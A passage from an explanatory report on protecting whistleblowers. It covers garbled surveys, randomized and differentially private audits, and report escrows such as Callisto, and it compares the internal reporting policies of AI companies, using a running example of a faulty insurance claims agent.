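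Garbling also changes the handler's decision. In the earlier example, a 10 percent chance of retaliation was enough to keep the handler silent. If managers retaliate in proportion to the chance that a complaint is real, a recorded "yes" now carries a 2.4 percent risk. Answering "no" carries some risk too, because the system might change the answer, so saying "yes" adds only 1.9 percentage points. The handler's expected loss, including effort, falls from 4.5 to about 1.3, and speaking up makes sense if it has at least a 13 percent chance of getting the agent fixed. A manager could still silence the handler by punishing everyone with a recorded "yes", but would then punish about three people who had not complained for every one who had.

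An employer can get more precise estimates by fixing the number of automatic complaints in advance, for example at exactly 100 in a survey of 500. This "blocked" garbling cuts the standard error in the example to about 1.2 points, but it protects staff less. If every team of five has exactly one automatic "yes", a manager who sees two "yes" answers in the same team knows that at least one is real.

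Chassang and Zehnder compared the methods in laboratory experiments with 720 students in Lausanne. Their theory predicted that randomized response would work no better than direct questions when people fear retaliation, and that hard garbling could work better. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (2024) reports that hard garbling did beat direct questions, but that randomized response also did better than predicted. False accusations caused a small, persistent bias in the estimates.

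### The experiment in Bangladesh

The first test outside a laboratory took place at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 workers. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 2,245 workers at two of the company's factories. Interviewers from an outside research institute phoned them outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

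The researchers randomly assigned workers to nine groups that combined three features:

- **Garbling:** interviewers recorded answers directly, or the system turned 20 percent of "no" answers into "yes".
- **Rapport:** interviewers used a standard introduction, or also chatted about family and hobbies, in a short or a long version.
- **Team identifiers:** interviewers asked for the worker's production team and supervisor, or left those questions out.

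The comparison group heard the standard introduction, got direct questions, and was asked about team and supervisor. Workers in the garbled groups heard that the system would record at least one answer in five as "yes", and that only the interviewer would know whether they had really said it. The interviewers entered preassigned codes in place of the answers. The researchers dropped all interviews by one interviewer who did not follow this procedure, as well as one interview with a worker under 18, and analyzed the remaining 2,143.

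| Findings of Boudreau and colleagues | Threats | Physical harassment | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 9.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Increase due to garbling, in percentage points | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Increase relative to the comparison group | 45% | 290% | 271% |
| All groups with direct questions | 8.7% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| All groups with garbling | 13.5% | 5.7% | 7.7% |

The largest percentage increases look more dramatic than they should because only about six people in the comparison group reported physical harassment and about seven reported sexual harassment. The increases in percentage points are a better guide, though they are also uncertain. In slides from 2024, Boudreau and colleagues calculated standard errors with their preregistered method, which puts the increase in reports of physical harassment between about 1 and 8 points. The 2023 paper reports narrower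 margins because it accounts for the blocked garbling. By either method, garbling clearly increased all three kinds of report.

Building rapport had no statistically significant effect overall. It may have encouraged women to report harassment and discouraged men, perhaps because all the interviewers were women. Leaving out the team and supervisor had no significant effect on reports of threats or sexual harassment, and only a weak, uncertain effect on reports of physical harassment. Workers may have assumed they could be identified anyway, since the manufacturer had supplied their phone numbers. An employer that deletes the team name from a survey and calls it anonymous may therefore get few additional complaints. Both measures seemed to help more when combined with garbling, but the evidence was statistically significant only for threats.

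### Whether workers understood the protection

The workers averaged less than seven years of schooling, so they might have misunderstood the garbling. About 9 percent got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted all those workers as answering "no", garbling still raised each kind of report by more than 3.5 points.

Workers may have responded to the reassurance that came with the garbling rather than to the garbling itself. The script for the garbled groups included the sentence "Our system is set up so that it's safe to report an issue", which the script for direct questions lacked. To check, the researchers asked everyone directly about another sensitive matter, whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Workers in the garbled groups were no more likely than the others to say "yes", so the script had apparently not made them more open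 in general. The researchers acknowledge that this check is not conclusive.

No one verified the complaints either. Boudreau and colleagues assumed that workers did not make false accusations, because reporting harassment carries a stigma. They also checked whether ambition might motivate false accusations, and found that garbling did not consistently have a larger effect on workers with enough schooling to become supervisors.

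A larger trial should help with all of these doubts. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues describe it in *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (2025). They planned to survey 5,377 workers and compare garbling rates of 1 and 20 percent, with reassurances matched more closely across groups. They also planned to ask about fatal accidents, which they can check against newspaper reports, to see whether garbling produces false complaints. They report having already replicated the main result in a community survey and a pilot. Boudreau's registry entry for the trial, last updated in January 2026, lists no results.

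If a rate of 1 percent encourages as many people to complain as 20 percent does, employers may be tempted to use the lower one because it gives much cleaner data. But with a true complaint rate of 6 percent, 86 percent of recorded complaints would be real, so staff would have very little deniability even though they felt safe.

### How harassment was spread across teams

Because the researchers knew how many complaints the system had added in each team, they could also estimate how harassment was distributed across teams. The estimates cover workers in the garbled groups who had named their team. At least one of these workers reported threats in 72 percent of teams, sexual harassment in 40 percent and physical harassment in 25 percent. A second worker reported the same kind of harassment in only 17 percent of the teams with reported threats, 14 percent of those with reported physical harassment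 and 8 percent of those with reported sexual harassment.

The problem therefore extended beyond a few bad supervisors. If every worker had the same 7.7 percent chance of reporting sexual harassment, 43 percent of groups of seven would include at least one worker who reported it, close to the researchers' estimate of 40 percent. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, the researchers told the manufacturer that firing every offender would be very costly and that changing managers' behavior might cost less.

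Boudreau and colleagues also conclude that victims are often isolated, so a firm that waits for a second complaint before acting would miss most cases. But the estimates cover about seven workers per team, and the teams averaged 53 members. At a rate of 7.7 percent, a team of 53 would have about four people willing to report sexual harassment under garbling, so a victim who is alone among the seven surveyed workers may well have fellow victims among the other 46.

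### Asking about an AI system

The manufacturer already knew that supervisors might harass workers, and needed to find out how often. At the insurer, nobody in charge has heard of the burst pipes, so a survey wouldn't ask about them. The handler could describe the problem in a comment box, but the system cannot garble a description the way it can garble a "yes" or "no". To let the handler deny having complained, it would have to invent other faults, and somebody would waste time investigating them.

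If the insurer knew enough to ask about burst pipes, it could pull the rejected claims and check them. Garbled questions are more useful for things the files don't show, such as "Has a manager discouraged you from overruling the agent?" or "Have you kept quiet about a fault in the agent this year?" Like the questions in Bangladesh, these concern how people treat each other, and an honest answer could anger a boss. The insurer could learn from a high rate of yes answers that it is missing warnings, but not what they are about.

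Noisy evidence may be easier to act on when it concerns software than when it concerns a person. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) explains that a garbled complaint could justify sending a manager on a training course or reviewing their conduct more thoroughly, but firing the manager would require further investigation. Auditing a hundred of the agent's decisions because of a false alarm takes some staff time but does the agent no injustice. An employer can randomize which complaints it investigates as well as which answers it records.

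This kind of survey is much less suited to knowledge that only a few people have. The analyst who knows that an executive had the agent configured to reject valid claims might be the only person with a real complaint in a survey of 500. That complaint would raise the expected number of recorded complaints from 100 to 100.8, but chance alone typically moves the total by about nine, so the board would not notice it.

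The analyst would also get little protection. Hard garbling never turns a "yes" into a "no", so a recorded "no" clears a suspect completely. If the executive obtained the file and knew that only five people had seen the evidence, there would be a 41 percent chance that the analyst was the only one of the five with a recorded "yes".

Repeating the survey also weakens deniability. Boudreau and colleagues favor hard garbling for continuous monitoring, but if the insurer asks the same question every month and draws new random answers each time, someone with nothing to report has less than a 1 percent chance of three automatic complaints in a row. If 6 percent of staff complain every month, a person with three recorded complaints in a row has an 89 percent chance of being one of them. The insurer could keep each person's automatic answer the same every month, but then a change from "no" to "yes"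 would expose a new complaint.

People may also change their behavior as they get used to the system. In their slides, Boudreau and colleagues warn that managers might retaliate more harshly and that workers might accuse managers who had done nothing wrong. Their partner firm eventually wanted to tie managers' incentives to workers' feedback, which would give workers more reason to make false accusations. At the insurer, a handler who wants the agent gone could likewise falsely claim to have seen faults. The insurer could check such a claim against the files more easily than the manufacturer could check what a supervisor had said in private.

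### Who can see the original answer

Respondents create the doubt themselves when they use Warner's spinner, but under hard garbling they have to trust whoever runs the system. The workers in Bangladesh had to believe that the interviewer would not repeat what they said and that the researchers would add false complaints.

Trust would be harder to justify at the insurer. If the survey runs on a company laptop that records the screen, the recording may show the handler clicking "yes" before the system adds any noise. An AI interviewer might keep a transcript. Either record would reveal the handler's original answer, even if the survey file alone would let them deny it.

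Even careful researchers may create such a record. dRi, a Bangladeshi research firm, describes a survey of garment workers that began in 2026. The survey used hard garbling for sensitive questions about harassment, and it used audio recordings to check the quality of interviews. The firm does not say whether the recordings included the sensitive questions. If they did, anyone with the audio could hear the real answers.

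People seem to care who can see their answers. *Unbiased and Accurate* (Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud, 2025) cites a study in Nigeria by Valente and colleagues in which respondents were less willing to give sensitive answers when the analysts could see individual responses. An insurer that wanted to use hard garbling would therefore do best to have an outside organization run the survey on phones or computers the insurer does not control, and delete the original answers as soon as the system has garbled them.

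A paper survey may be simpler. Crépon and colleagues asked people in Egypt whether they planned to migrate to Europe without official documents. Respondents marked an unsigned sheet in private, folded it and mixed it with others in a transparent bag. In a study of 8,385 people, the results matched those of a list experiment, in which people reveal only how many statements on a list are true for them. Both methods gave higher estimates of planned migration than direct questions did. The bag method's estimates were about as precise as those from direct questions, while the list experiment's were much less precise.

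If the insurer collected the sheets in a bag, staff would avoid the logs and wouldn't have to trust a program. A handler could also write "burst pipes" on the sheet, though somebody might recognize the handwriting. But staff would have to vote in person, and a team of three would need to mix its sheets with other teams' sheets.

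## Investigations and shared reports that protect the person who reported

A garbled survey can hide who complained, but someone still has to act on the complaint, and that can reveal who made it. Suppose the analyst tells the board in confidence that an executive had the claims agent configured to reject valid claims. A week later, auditors examine the agent's settings. The executive never sees the report, but only five people knew enough to prompt the audit, so the executive can infer that one of them probably talked.

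The board could wait a few months before sending anyone, though customers would keep losing money in the meantime. It could also send auditors at times when nobody has reported anything, so a visit would no longer prove that somebody had made a report.

### Why a predictable investigator invites threats

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyzes this problem as a game with three players, who at the insurer would be the board, the executive and the analyst. The board wants to use the analyst's messages to decide when to step in. The executive can threaten to punish the analyst if the board steps in.

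If the board investigates after every report and never otherwise, the executive never has to carry out the threatened punishment, because the analyst stays silent and no investigation follows. The board hears nothing and may conclude that all is well.

Now suppose the board also investigates at random in one year out of five. The executive cannot tell a random investigation from one that the analyst caused, so to keep the threat believable, the executive has to punish the analyst after either kind, even if the analyst said nothing. If the executive gains 5 a year from the misconduct and loses 30 in lawsuits, lost expertise and awkward questions each time an analyst is punished, the executive now loses an average of 6 a year by keeping up the threat. That makes the threat no longer worth making, even before counting the chance that a random investigation exposes the misconduct.

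The board therefore has to be somewhat unresponsive to reports if it wants to receive any, and as a result it investigates some people who have done nothing wrong. The protection also depends on retaliation having consequences for the executive. An executive who can ruin a career without consequences, for example by quietly withholding good assignments, loses nothing by punishing people who kept quiet.

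A Brazilian anti-corruption program shows how people respond when an investigation clearly wasn't prompted by a report. The federal government chose municipalities for audit by lottery, and each had about a 1.3 percent chance of selection per draw, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*. Muço (2019), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, examined complaints to the federal audit agency from 2000 to 2012. As soon as the agency announced an audit, the likelihood of a complaint from that municipality rose to three or four times its earlier average. Anonymous complaints rose too. The increase was about 5 percentage points in the most corrupt third of municipalities and 2 points in the least corrupt third.

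Muço offers two explanations for the rise in complaints, and the rise fits either. A mayor whose town was chosen by lottery had no reason to blame an informer for the audit. Residents also knew that auditors were coming, so a complaint was more likely to have an effect. An employer can copy the arrangement without knowing which explanation matters more. The insurer could choose by lottery which of its automated systems to audit next, announce the result and have the auditors interview everyone who works with that system, so that talking to them doesn't suggest that someone has complained.

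### A limit on what investigations reveal

A lottery protects reporters because it ignores what they say, which also means that it sends auditors to many places where nothing is wrong. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, looked for a rule that follows the reports without exposing any single one. They imagine an auditor with a fixed list of targets, which could be whole organizations, teams, product lines or safety processes. Each round has four steps:

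1. The auditor receives new confidential reports about the targets.
2. The auditor chooses one target and investigates it.
3. The audited organizations see which target the auditor chose.
4. The auditor resets the count of reports about that target to zero, on the assumption that the investigation has dealt with them.

The person trying to identify the reporter is an insider at the audited organization. This insider knows the auditor's rule, sees the whole sequence of audits, and knows about every report except one. The insider tries to work out from the audits whether somebody filed that one.

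Richter and Kusner limit how well anyone can do this with a form of differential privacy, a standard from computer science for publishing results without revealing whether they include any one person's data. For every set A of possible audit sequences, they require that

|P(A if somebody filed the report) − P(A if nobody did)| ≤ δ

A smaller δ gives the reporter more protection. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the executive thinks it equally likely that the analyst did or didn't report. Whatever method the executive uses to guess, it will conclude "reported" with some probability x if the analyst did report and y if not. The guess is right with probability

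½x + ½(1 − y) = ½ + ½(x − y)

Since x can exceed y by at most 0.1, the executive guesses right at most 55 percent of the time. If the executive instead initially thinks each of five people is 20 percent likely to have reported, guessing that a particular person did not report is already right 80 percent of the time. Watching the audits can raise that to at most 82 percent.

These figures are averages, and a reporter may care more about the worst case. A rule could satisfy the definition and still expose one reporter in ten with certainty, while revealing nothing about the other nine. The method Richter and Kusner recommend spreads the risk more evenly.

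The guarantee also limits what one report can achieve. It applies to any set of audit sequences, including those in which the auditor investigates this target within a year, so a single report can raise the probability of that investigation by at most δ. If an audit is the only way to get the claims agent corrected, then p in the decision rule, the analyst's chance of getting a fix by speaking, is at most 0.1. At the stakes used earlier (10 for a fix, 40 for retaliation, 0.5 for effort), the expected gain drops from 3 to at most 1. Speaking then makes sense only if it raises the chance of retaliation by less than 1.25 percentage points.

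Even with this guarantee, a report can make retaliation more likely. If an executive punishes the analyst after every audit, whatever caused it, the report raises the chance of retaliation by exactly as much as it raises the chance of an audit. Chassang and Padró i Miquel analyzed this threat, which fails only if carrying it out would be too damaging for the executive. Deniability protects the analyst better against an executive who wants to punish only the person who actually reported.

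However, reports from different people add up. Ten reports could together change the probability of an audit by as much as 100 percentage points, so this kind of protection suits problems that many people have seen.

### Why noisy counts work better than a random choice

An auditor who always investigates the target with the most reports gives the people who report no useful protection. If there are ten targets and no reports, each has a 10 percent chance of selection. One report about the claims agent raises its chance to 100 percent, so an audit of that agent is strong evidence that someone reported it.

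One remedy is to apply randomized response, the idea behind Warner's spinner, to the choice of target. The auditor follows the reports in some rounds and picks a target at random in the rest. If f is the share of rounds in which the auditor follows the reports, a single report raises its target's chance from 10 percent to f + (1 − f)/10, an increase of 0.9f. Keeping that increase within δ = 0.1 limits f to at most one-ninth. The auditor must therefore pick at random at least eight times in nine, and misses the most-reported target at least 80 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if the auditor ignored the reports completely.

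This rule needs enough randomness to hide a single report, but it applies the same amount whether the lead is one report or a hundred, even though the evidence is overwhelming in the second case.

Richter and Kusner add the randomness to the counts. The auditor counts the reports about each target since that target's last audit, adds random noise to each count, and investigates the target with the highest noisy count. The noise can hide one report, but it can't hide a target's large lead over the others.

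If the auditor added unrelated noise in every round, the noise would tend to average out and expose the reports. In the version Richter and Kusner use, each round's random draw also carries over into later totals with a shrinking weight: one-half in the next round, three-eighths in the one after, and so on. With δ at 0.1, the typical error in a total is about 10 reports after 100 rounds. A system designed for 1,000 rounds needs an error of about 13, so protecting reports for much longer adds only a little error.

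The following figures come from applying their formulas to ten targets, nine of which have no reports, after 100 rounds in which none of them was audited.

| Lead of the most-reported target | Chance that noisy counts miss it | Chance that a randomized choice misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 report | 88% | 80–89% |
| 5 reports | 80% | 80–89% |
| 10 reports | 66% | 80–89% |
| 20 reports | 33% | 80–89% |
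| 40 reports | 2% | 80–89% |

Richter and Kusner found the same pattern in simulations with 5 to 200 targets. They also simulated 1,000 rounds of audits of 50 targets, where one target drew an average of one report per round and the others each averaged one every five rounds. They measured how many pending reports the auditor passed over by not choosing the most-reported target. An auditor using noisy counts did almost as well as one who followed the reports, while an auditor using the randomized choice did much worse.

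### What the guarantee leaves out

Noisy counts would help the insurer little. It might receive only a handful of reports a year about its automated systems, and if one system leads the others by a single report, the counts would point to the wrong system 88 percent of the time, barely better than choosing at random. How often the insurer audits matters more. If it has ten systems and audits one at random each month, each has a 72 percent chance of being audited within a year, even if nobody reports anything. Noisy counts better suit a regulator that covers a whole industry, because reports about one company could outnumber those about the others by dozens.

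Richter and Kusner suggest that a public authority, an AI safety institute or an outside evaluator could use noisy counts to decide which AI developers to examine. Only a few companies build the most advanced systems, so the auditor might have to treat individual teams or safety processes as targets, each with few potential reporters. Leads of 20 reports would then be rare, and the auditor would face much the same problem as the insurer.

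The protection also weakens with each report a person files. Someone who files three reports gets a guarantee of 3δ, so at δ = 0.1 an insider starting from even odds could guess right up to 65 percent of the time. This is a problem for the claims handler, who might reasonably report again each month as more customers call about burst pipes. The auditor could count each person only once per audit, but would then need to know who filed each report.

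The guarantee covers only what outsiders can infer from the audits. The auditor still knows a great deal, and the guarantee assumes that the auditor never leaks the reports. An audit committee that is close to the executive would not meet that assumption. Richter and Kusner also had no data from a real auditing program, so nobody knows whether staff would understand the protection or trust it enough to speak.

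An auditor can also expose the handler after arriving. If the auditor asks for only the eleven claims in the handler's report, the choice of files identifies the handler, even if the choice of target did not. The auditor should ask for every rejected water-damage claim from that quarter, or a large random sample, and look for the pattern there. Richter and Kusner say their guarantee does not cover overly narrow audits or leaks from access logs.

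### Reports that wait for a second reporter

Another way to protect reporters is to ensure that none of them has to be the first to come forward. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, proposed that a trusted intermediary hold an allegation and pass it on only under conditions the reporter agreed to in advance. In their example, a victim of sexual harassment deposits a complaint that the intermediary will forward only after receiving at least one more allegation against the same person. They also discuss using such escrows for corporate and public whistleblowing.

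An escrow would help the handler mainly by reducing the disadvantage of complaining alone, since two people who noticed the same thing independently are harder to dismiss as troublemakers than one. It also changes the volunteer's dilemma, in which each witness waits for someone else to speak. If nothing happens until two people report, a colleague's report no longer makes the handler's unnecessary.

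The best-known escrow is Callisto, an American nonprofit for survivors of sexual assault at universities. Twelve campuses with 149,000 students were using its software in December 2017, according to WGBH's *A Tech-Based Tool to Address Campus Sexual Assault* (2017). Students could write a private, time-stamped record, send it to their university, or enter the perpetrator's identity into a matching system, according to Callisto's report on the 2017–18 academic year.

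According to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026), Callisto later moved away from the universities because it found them more concerned with their reputations than with survivors. Since October 2023, anyone with an American university email address has been able to use its service directly. A survivor enters an identifier for the perpetrator, such as a social media handle. If another survivor enters the same one, a legal counselor contacts each of them separately and explains their options. Neither learns who the other is unless both agree. Encryption prevents even Callisto's engineers from reading the records.

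Callisto reports that 15 percent of the entries in a two-year pilot produced a match, so an escrow can find people who would not otherwise have known about each other. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger also relay Callisto's finding that early users were six times as likely to report an assault and three times as likely to seek support. The comparison is weak evidence that the software caused the difference, since students who look for a reporting tool are probably already more willing to report.

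People accused of assault often enter their own identifiers into Callisto, presumably to find out whether anyone has named them, so its counselors check that each report is genuine before doing anything else. The same risk would matter at any employer. At the insurer, the executive could enter a false complaint about the claims agent and wait for a match. An escrow that simply introduced the two reporters would reveal the analyst's identity to the executive.

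Matching is also harder for faults in software than for people. Two survivors reporting the same person can type the same handle, but two claims handlers reporting the same fault might describe it differently, one as "burst pipes" and the other as "wear exclusion applied too often". A language model could recognize that these describe the same problem, but it would have to read both complaints, so whoever ran the model might be able to read them too. A form with fields for the system's name and the policy clause would be cruder, but the escrow could match the entries while they were encrypted.

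Making people depend on each other's reports can also make those reports weaker evidence. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a potential abuser whose punishment would be large compared with the benefit of abuse. The abuser has reason not to harm several people, and each victim is more inclined to report if others are likely to do so. Reports then depend partly on what people expect others to do, and in the model they can become almost useless as evidence, which leaves abuse common. Pei and Strulovici propose reducing the punishment as one remedy. The problem applies more to the executive than to the claims agent, because the agent doesn't limit its errors to avoid a second witness, and an auditor can check its decisions against the files.

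### Two reports from a small team

An escrow needs at least two people who both know about the problem and are willing to report it. If three witnesses each report with a probability of 5 percent, independently of one another, the chance of at least two reports is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7 percent. The chance of at least one report is 14 percent, so waiting for a second one loses about 95 percent of the cases that an ordinary channel would have caught.

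| | 3 witnesses | 20 witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one report | 14% | 64% |
| Chance of at least two reports | 0.7% | 26% |
| Willingness each witness needs for an escrow to do as well as an ordinary channel | 24% | 11% |

The calculation assumes that the escrow leaves people's willingness to report unchanged, but its purpose is to raise it. In a team of 20, an escrow would break even if it roughly doubled each person's willingness. In a team of three, it would have to raise it almost fivefold. The small team's chance is also low without the assumption that people decide independently. In the earlier example where half of all workplaces are silent, the chance that at least two of three witnesses report is only 1.4 percent.

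Small teams also get less anonymity from an escrow. When it releases reports from two members of a three-person team, a manager who knows nothing else and suspects any one member has a two-in-three chance of being right, compared with one in three for a single anonymous report. The two reporters do, however, have each other's support.

Waiting also does more damage when the harm is ongoing. A complaint about a past event may lose little from a year in escrow, but the claims agent would keep rejecting valid claims while the report waited. The handler should at least be able to set a date on which the escrow forwards the report even without a match, or to withdraw the report and send it through another channel.

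An escrow could work much better if it covered several employers. Suppose ten insurers buy the same claims agent, and three handlers at each insurer see the same fault. If each handler has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least two reports among the 30 is 45 percent. A regulator or trade body would have to run the escrow, since no single insurer could see the others' complaints. This would help with a fault that the vendor built into the product. But the analyst's evidence concerns an instruction that one executive gave at one insurer, so a match would still have to come from one of the other four people who knew.

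## Reporting channels inside AI companies

The channels that AI companies describe publicly are simpler than an escrow. An employee reports a concern to the company, which decides who will examine it and what to tell the employee. The employee has to trust the organization whose conduct is in question, so the company's advance promises matter, as does whether staff believe them.

### How OpenAI came to publish its policy

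In May 2024, the public learned that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements (promises not to criticize the company) to keep their vested equity. Whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, and OpenAI has since dropped the requirement, according to The Information.

That June, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about the technology's risks. *AI Companies*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), quotes their call for a "verifiably anonymous process" for taking concerns to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent expert organization. AIWI is a nonprofit that supports insiders and campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

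In July, insiders objected that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before going to a regulator, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts. OpenAI denied ever barring such disclosures. In October, it became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy.

OpenAI now says it uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where both sides agree not to criticize each other. Its confidentiality clauses can still restrict what staff tell the public, but not what they tell the company or a regulator. When OpenAI (2026) announced its revised policy, it cited national security to defend a distinction between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets.

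### Two routes for a report at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company. They can report misconduct or an "AI Safety Concern", and OpenAI handles the two differently.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A breach of law or company policy, or a workplace hazard | A risk of harm from OpenAI's technology |
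| Where to take it | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Ordinary work discussions, or Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time |
| Who examines it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team | Compliance, with subject experts |
| What they try to establish | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
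| Stated deadlines | Acknowledgment within 2 business days (a target), update within 30 days | None |
| Board involvement | Possible notice to the Audit Committee | Possible referral to the Safety and Security Committee |

OpenAI's Integrity Line hotline accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance ask the reporter questions without learning who they are. OpenAI says it cannot access the line's metadata to identify anyone. But it could still identify a reporter from clues in the report or records on a work laptop, and it reportedly already searches internal messages and file access for leakers.

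The safety route lets someone in the claims handler's position report a model they think is dangerous without knowing whether anyone broke a rule. An investigator looking only for violations might find none and close the case, even if the model was unsafe.

But OpenAI promises less to people who use this route. It states that the review is not a formal investigation, and Compliance may conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision that the appropriate people are already handling. Suppose an engineer reports that testers had too little time to examine a new model. Compliance could find that senior staff knowingly accepted the short schedule, then tell the engineer that the review is over, without anyone having to explain why the schedule was acceptable. The State Department's dissent channel, by contrast, normally requires a substantive reply.

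The line between the two routes is also unclear. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks, as an example of a safety concern, but it counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. A formal investigation of the engineer's report may therefore depend on whether the violation was intentional, which the engineer probably doesn't know.

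Gathering evidence can be risky too. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include taking documents outside its IT system, unless the law protects doing so, and using unauthorized communication channels. An engineer who saves test results to a personal drive, or discusses them in a private messaging app to avoid the company's logs, could be investigated.

OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, and may discipline or dismiss those responsible. For some complaints, such as harassment, it may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case. But its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager could describe a bad review of someone who reported a concern as ordinary performance management.

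### Anthropic's narrower policy

In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy on reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework of safety commitments. An unpublished internal policy covers other breaches of law or company rules. Prospective employees therefore cannot read Anthropic's rules for reporting fraud or harassment before they join, as they can at OpenAI.

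According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, an outside supplier. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. The recipient therefore understands the safety commitments, but may also have approved the decision at issue, even when the reporter has not accused them of anything.

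AIWI credits Anthropic with publishing its policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. The absence of regulatory pressure is debatable, since California had passed a law requiring anonymous internal channels less than three months earlier. Anthropic also promised to monitor compliance through internal and external reviews, which AIWI considers a first among leading AI companies.

A revision in February 2026 added ways to report and let employees ask informally about a possible violation, which could help people who think they need solid proof before saying anything. AIWI's Third Opinion service offers something similar to insiders at any company, letting them anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

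Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two other channels: an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. A forum suits concerns that people are willing to discuss openly, and colleagues may add evidence, but it gives little protection to someone who fears their manager.

### What the other companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, examined nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence available up to June 3, 2026. It found public whistleblowing policies only at OpenAI and Anthropic.

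Google DeepMind relies on Google's public code of conduct and on internal policies that outsiders cannot read. The code lists people to contact and forbids retaliation. Google told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that its agreements could limit public disclosure but not reports to the company or regulators.

Meta summarizes its whistleblower policy in a public code of conduct but gives the full text only to staff. It is developing a separate procedure for reporting violations of its AI safety framework and catastrophic risks. Employees will be able to report anonymously, and every report will ultimately reach an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee who thinks the Chief AI Officer is rushing a release may hesitate to use a channel that leads to that officer.

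xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has no public policy. In late 2025, it said that its internal policy explicitly covered only violations of law, set no deadlines and specified no technical measures to protect anonymous reporters. It did not answer the institute's 2026 survey.

The index does not grade Microsoft but mentions it, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as a large company that is highly transparent about whistleblowing. Such companies publish annual statistics on whistleblowing reports, but none of the major AI developers that AIWI tracks does. Publication is common elsewhere, and AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54 percent of about 70 Dutch companies released figures on whistleblowing cases.

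### How outsiders score the policies

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) compares OpenAI's original three-page policy with its 13-page replacement. AIWI and outside experts had assessed the original against the European Union's directive and the best-practice principles of Transparency International, an anti-corruption organization, and made 13 recommendations. In a preliminary review, AIWI found that the new policy wholly or partly addressed eight of them. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations.

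AIWI welcomed the separate route for safety concerns and the new deadlines in OpenAI's policy, but found no right to appeal and no clear sign that staff could enforce the promises in court. Outside the European Union, OpenAI does not commit to asking people who report concerns for consent before sharing their identity more widely. The policy also omits several things California law requires, such as monthly updates, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

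The Future of Life Institute, with AIWI's support, scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, drawn mainly from international standards for whistleblowing systems. These are the results for the four highest-scoring companies:

| Future of Life Institute's scores | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
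| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Oversight of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

Anthropic scores well in the AI category because it explicitly protects people who report that the company has misled outside evaluators or regulators. It scores badly in the investigations category, partly because the institute found no deadline for acknowledging a report or telling the person who made it what happened. xAI scored 1.0 overall, and the remaining four companies scored 0.5 or less.

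The small differences between the top scores mean little. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy explicitly provides it. Changing that score to 10 would raise OpenAI's overall result to about 5.6. OpenAI also received full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, probably because it told the institute that staff can report to a board member or committee. Employees would not find that option in the published policy.

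In scoring Google, the institute relied heavily on the company's own survey answers about policies that outsiders cannot check. It also gave 0 wherever it had no information, so a low score can reflect either a bad system or an undisclosed one.

None of the nine companies earned points for tracking whether its reporting system works, having an outsider certify it, or monitoring retaliation for a year after an investigation. None earned points for a policy on how long it keeps reports and when it deletes them. A deletion date would help protect someone who worries that AI could later match their anonymous complaint to their emails.

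The index also grades the companies' safety frameworks on criteria from the nonprofit SaferAI, which include a safety-oriented culture. Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. Each grade covers the whole framework, including how the company identifies and treats risks, so it is weak evidence of whether staff feel able to speak up.

### When company lawyers handle reports

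A company's lawyers have a duty to protect the company. If an employee reports that a model is unsafe and later sues over a dismissal, the legal team that received the report may have to help defend the company against that employee. The company might also withhold discussions of the report by invoking attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep communications with its lawyers out of court. Transformer and AIWI both criticized OpenAI's original policy for giving its legal team so much control.

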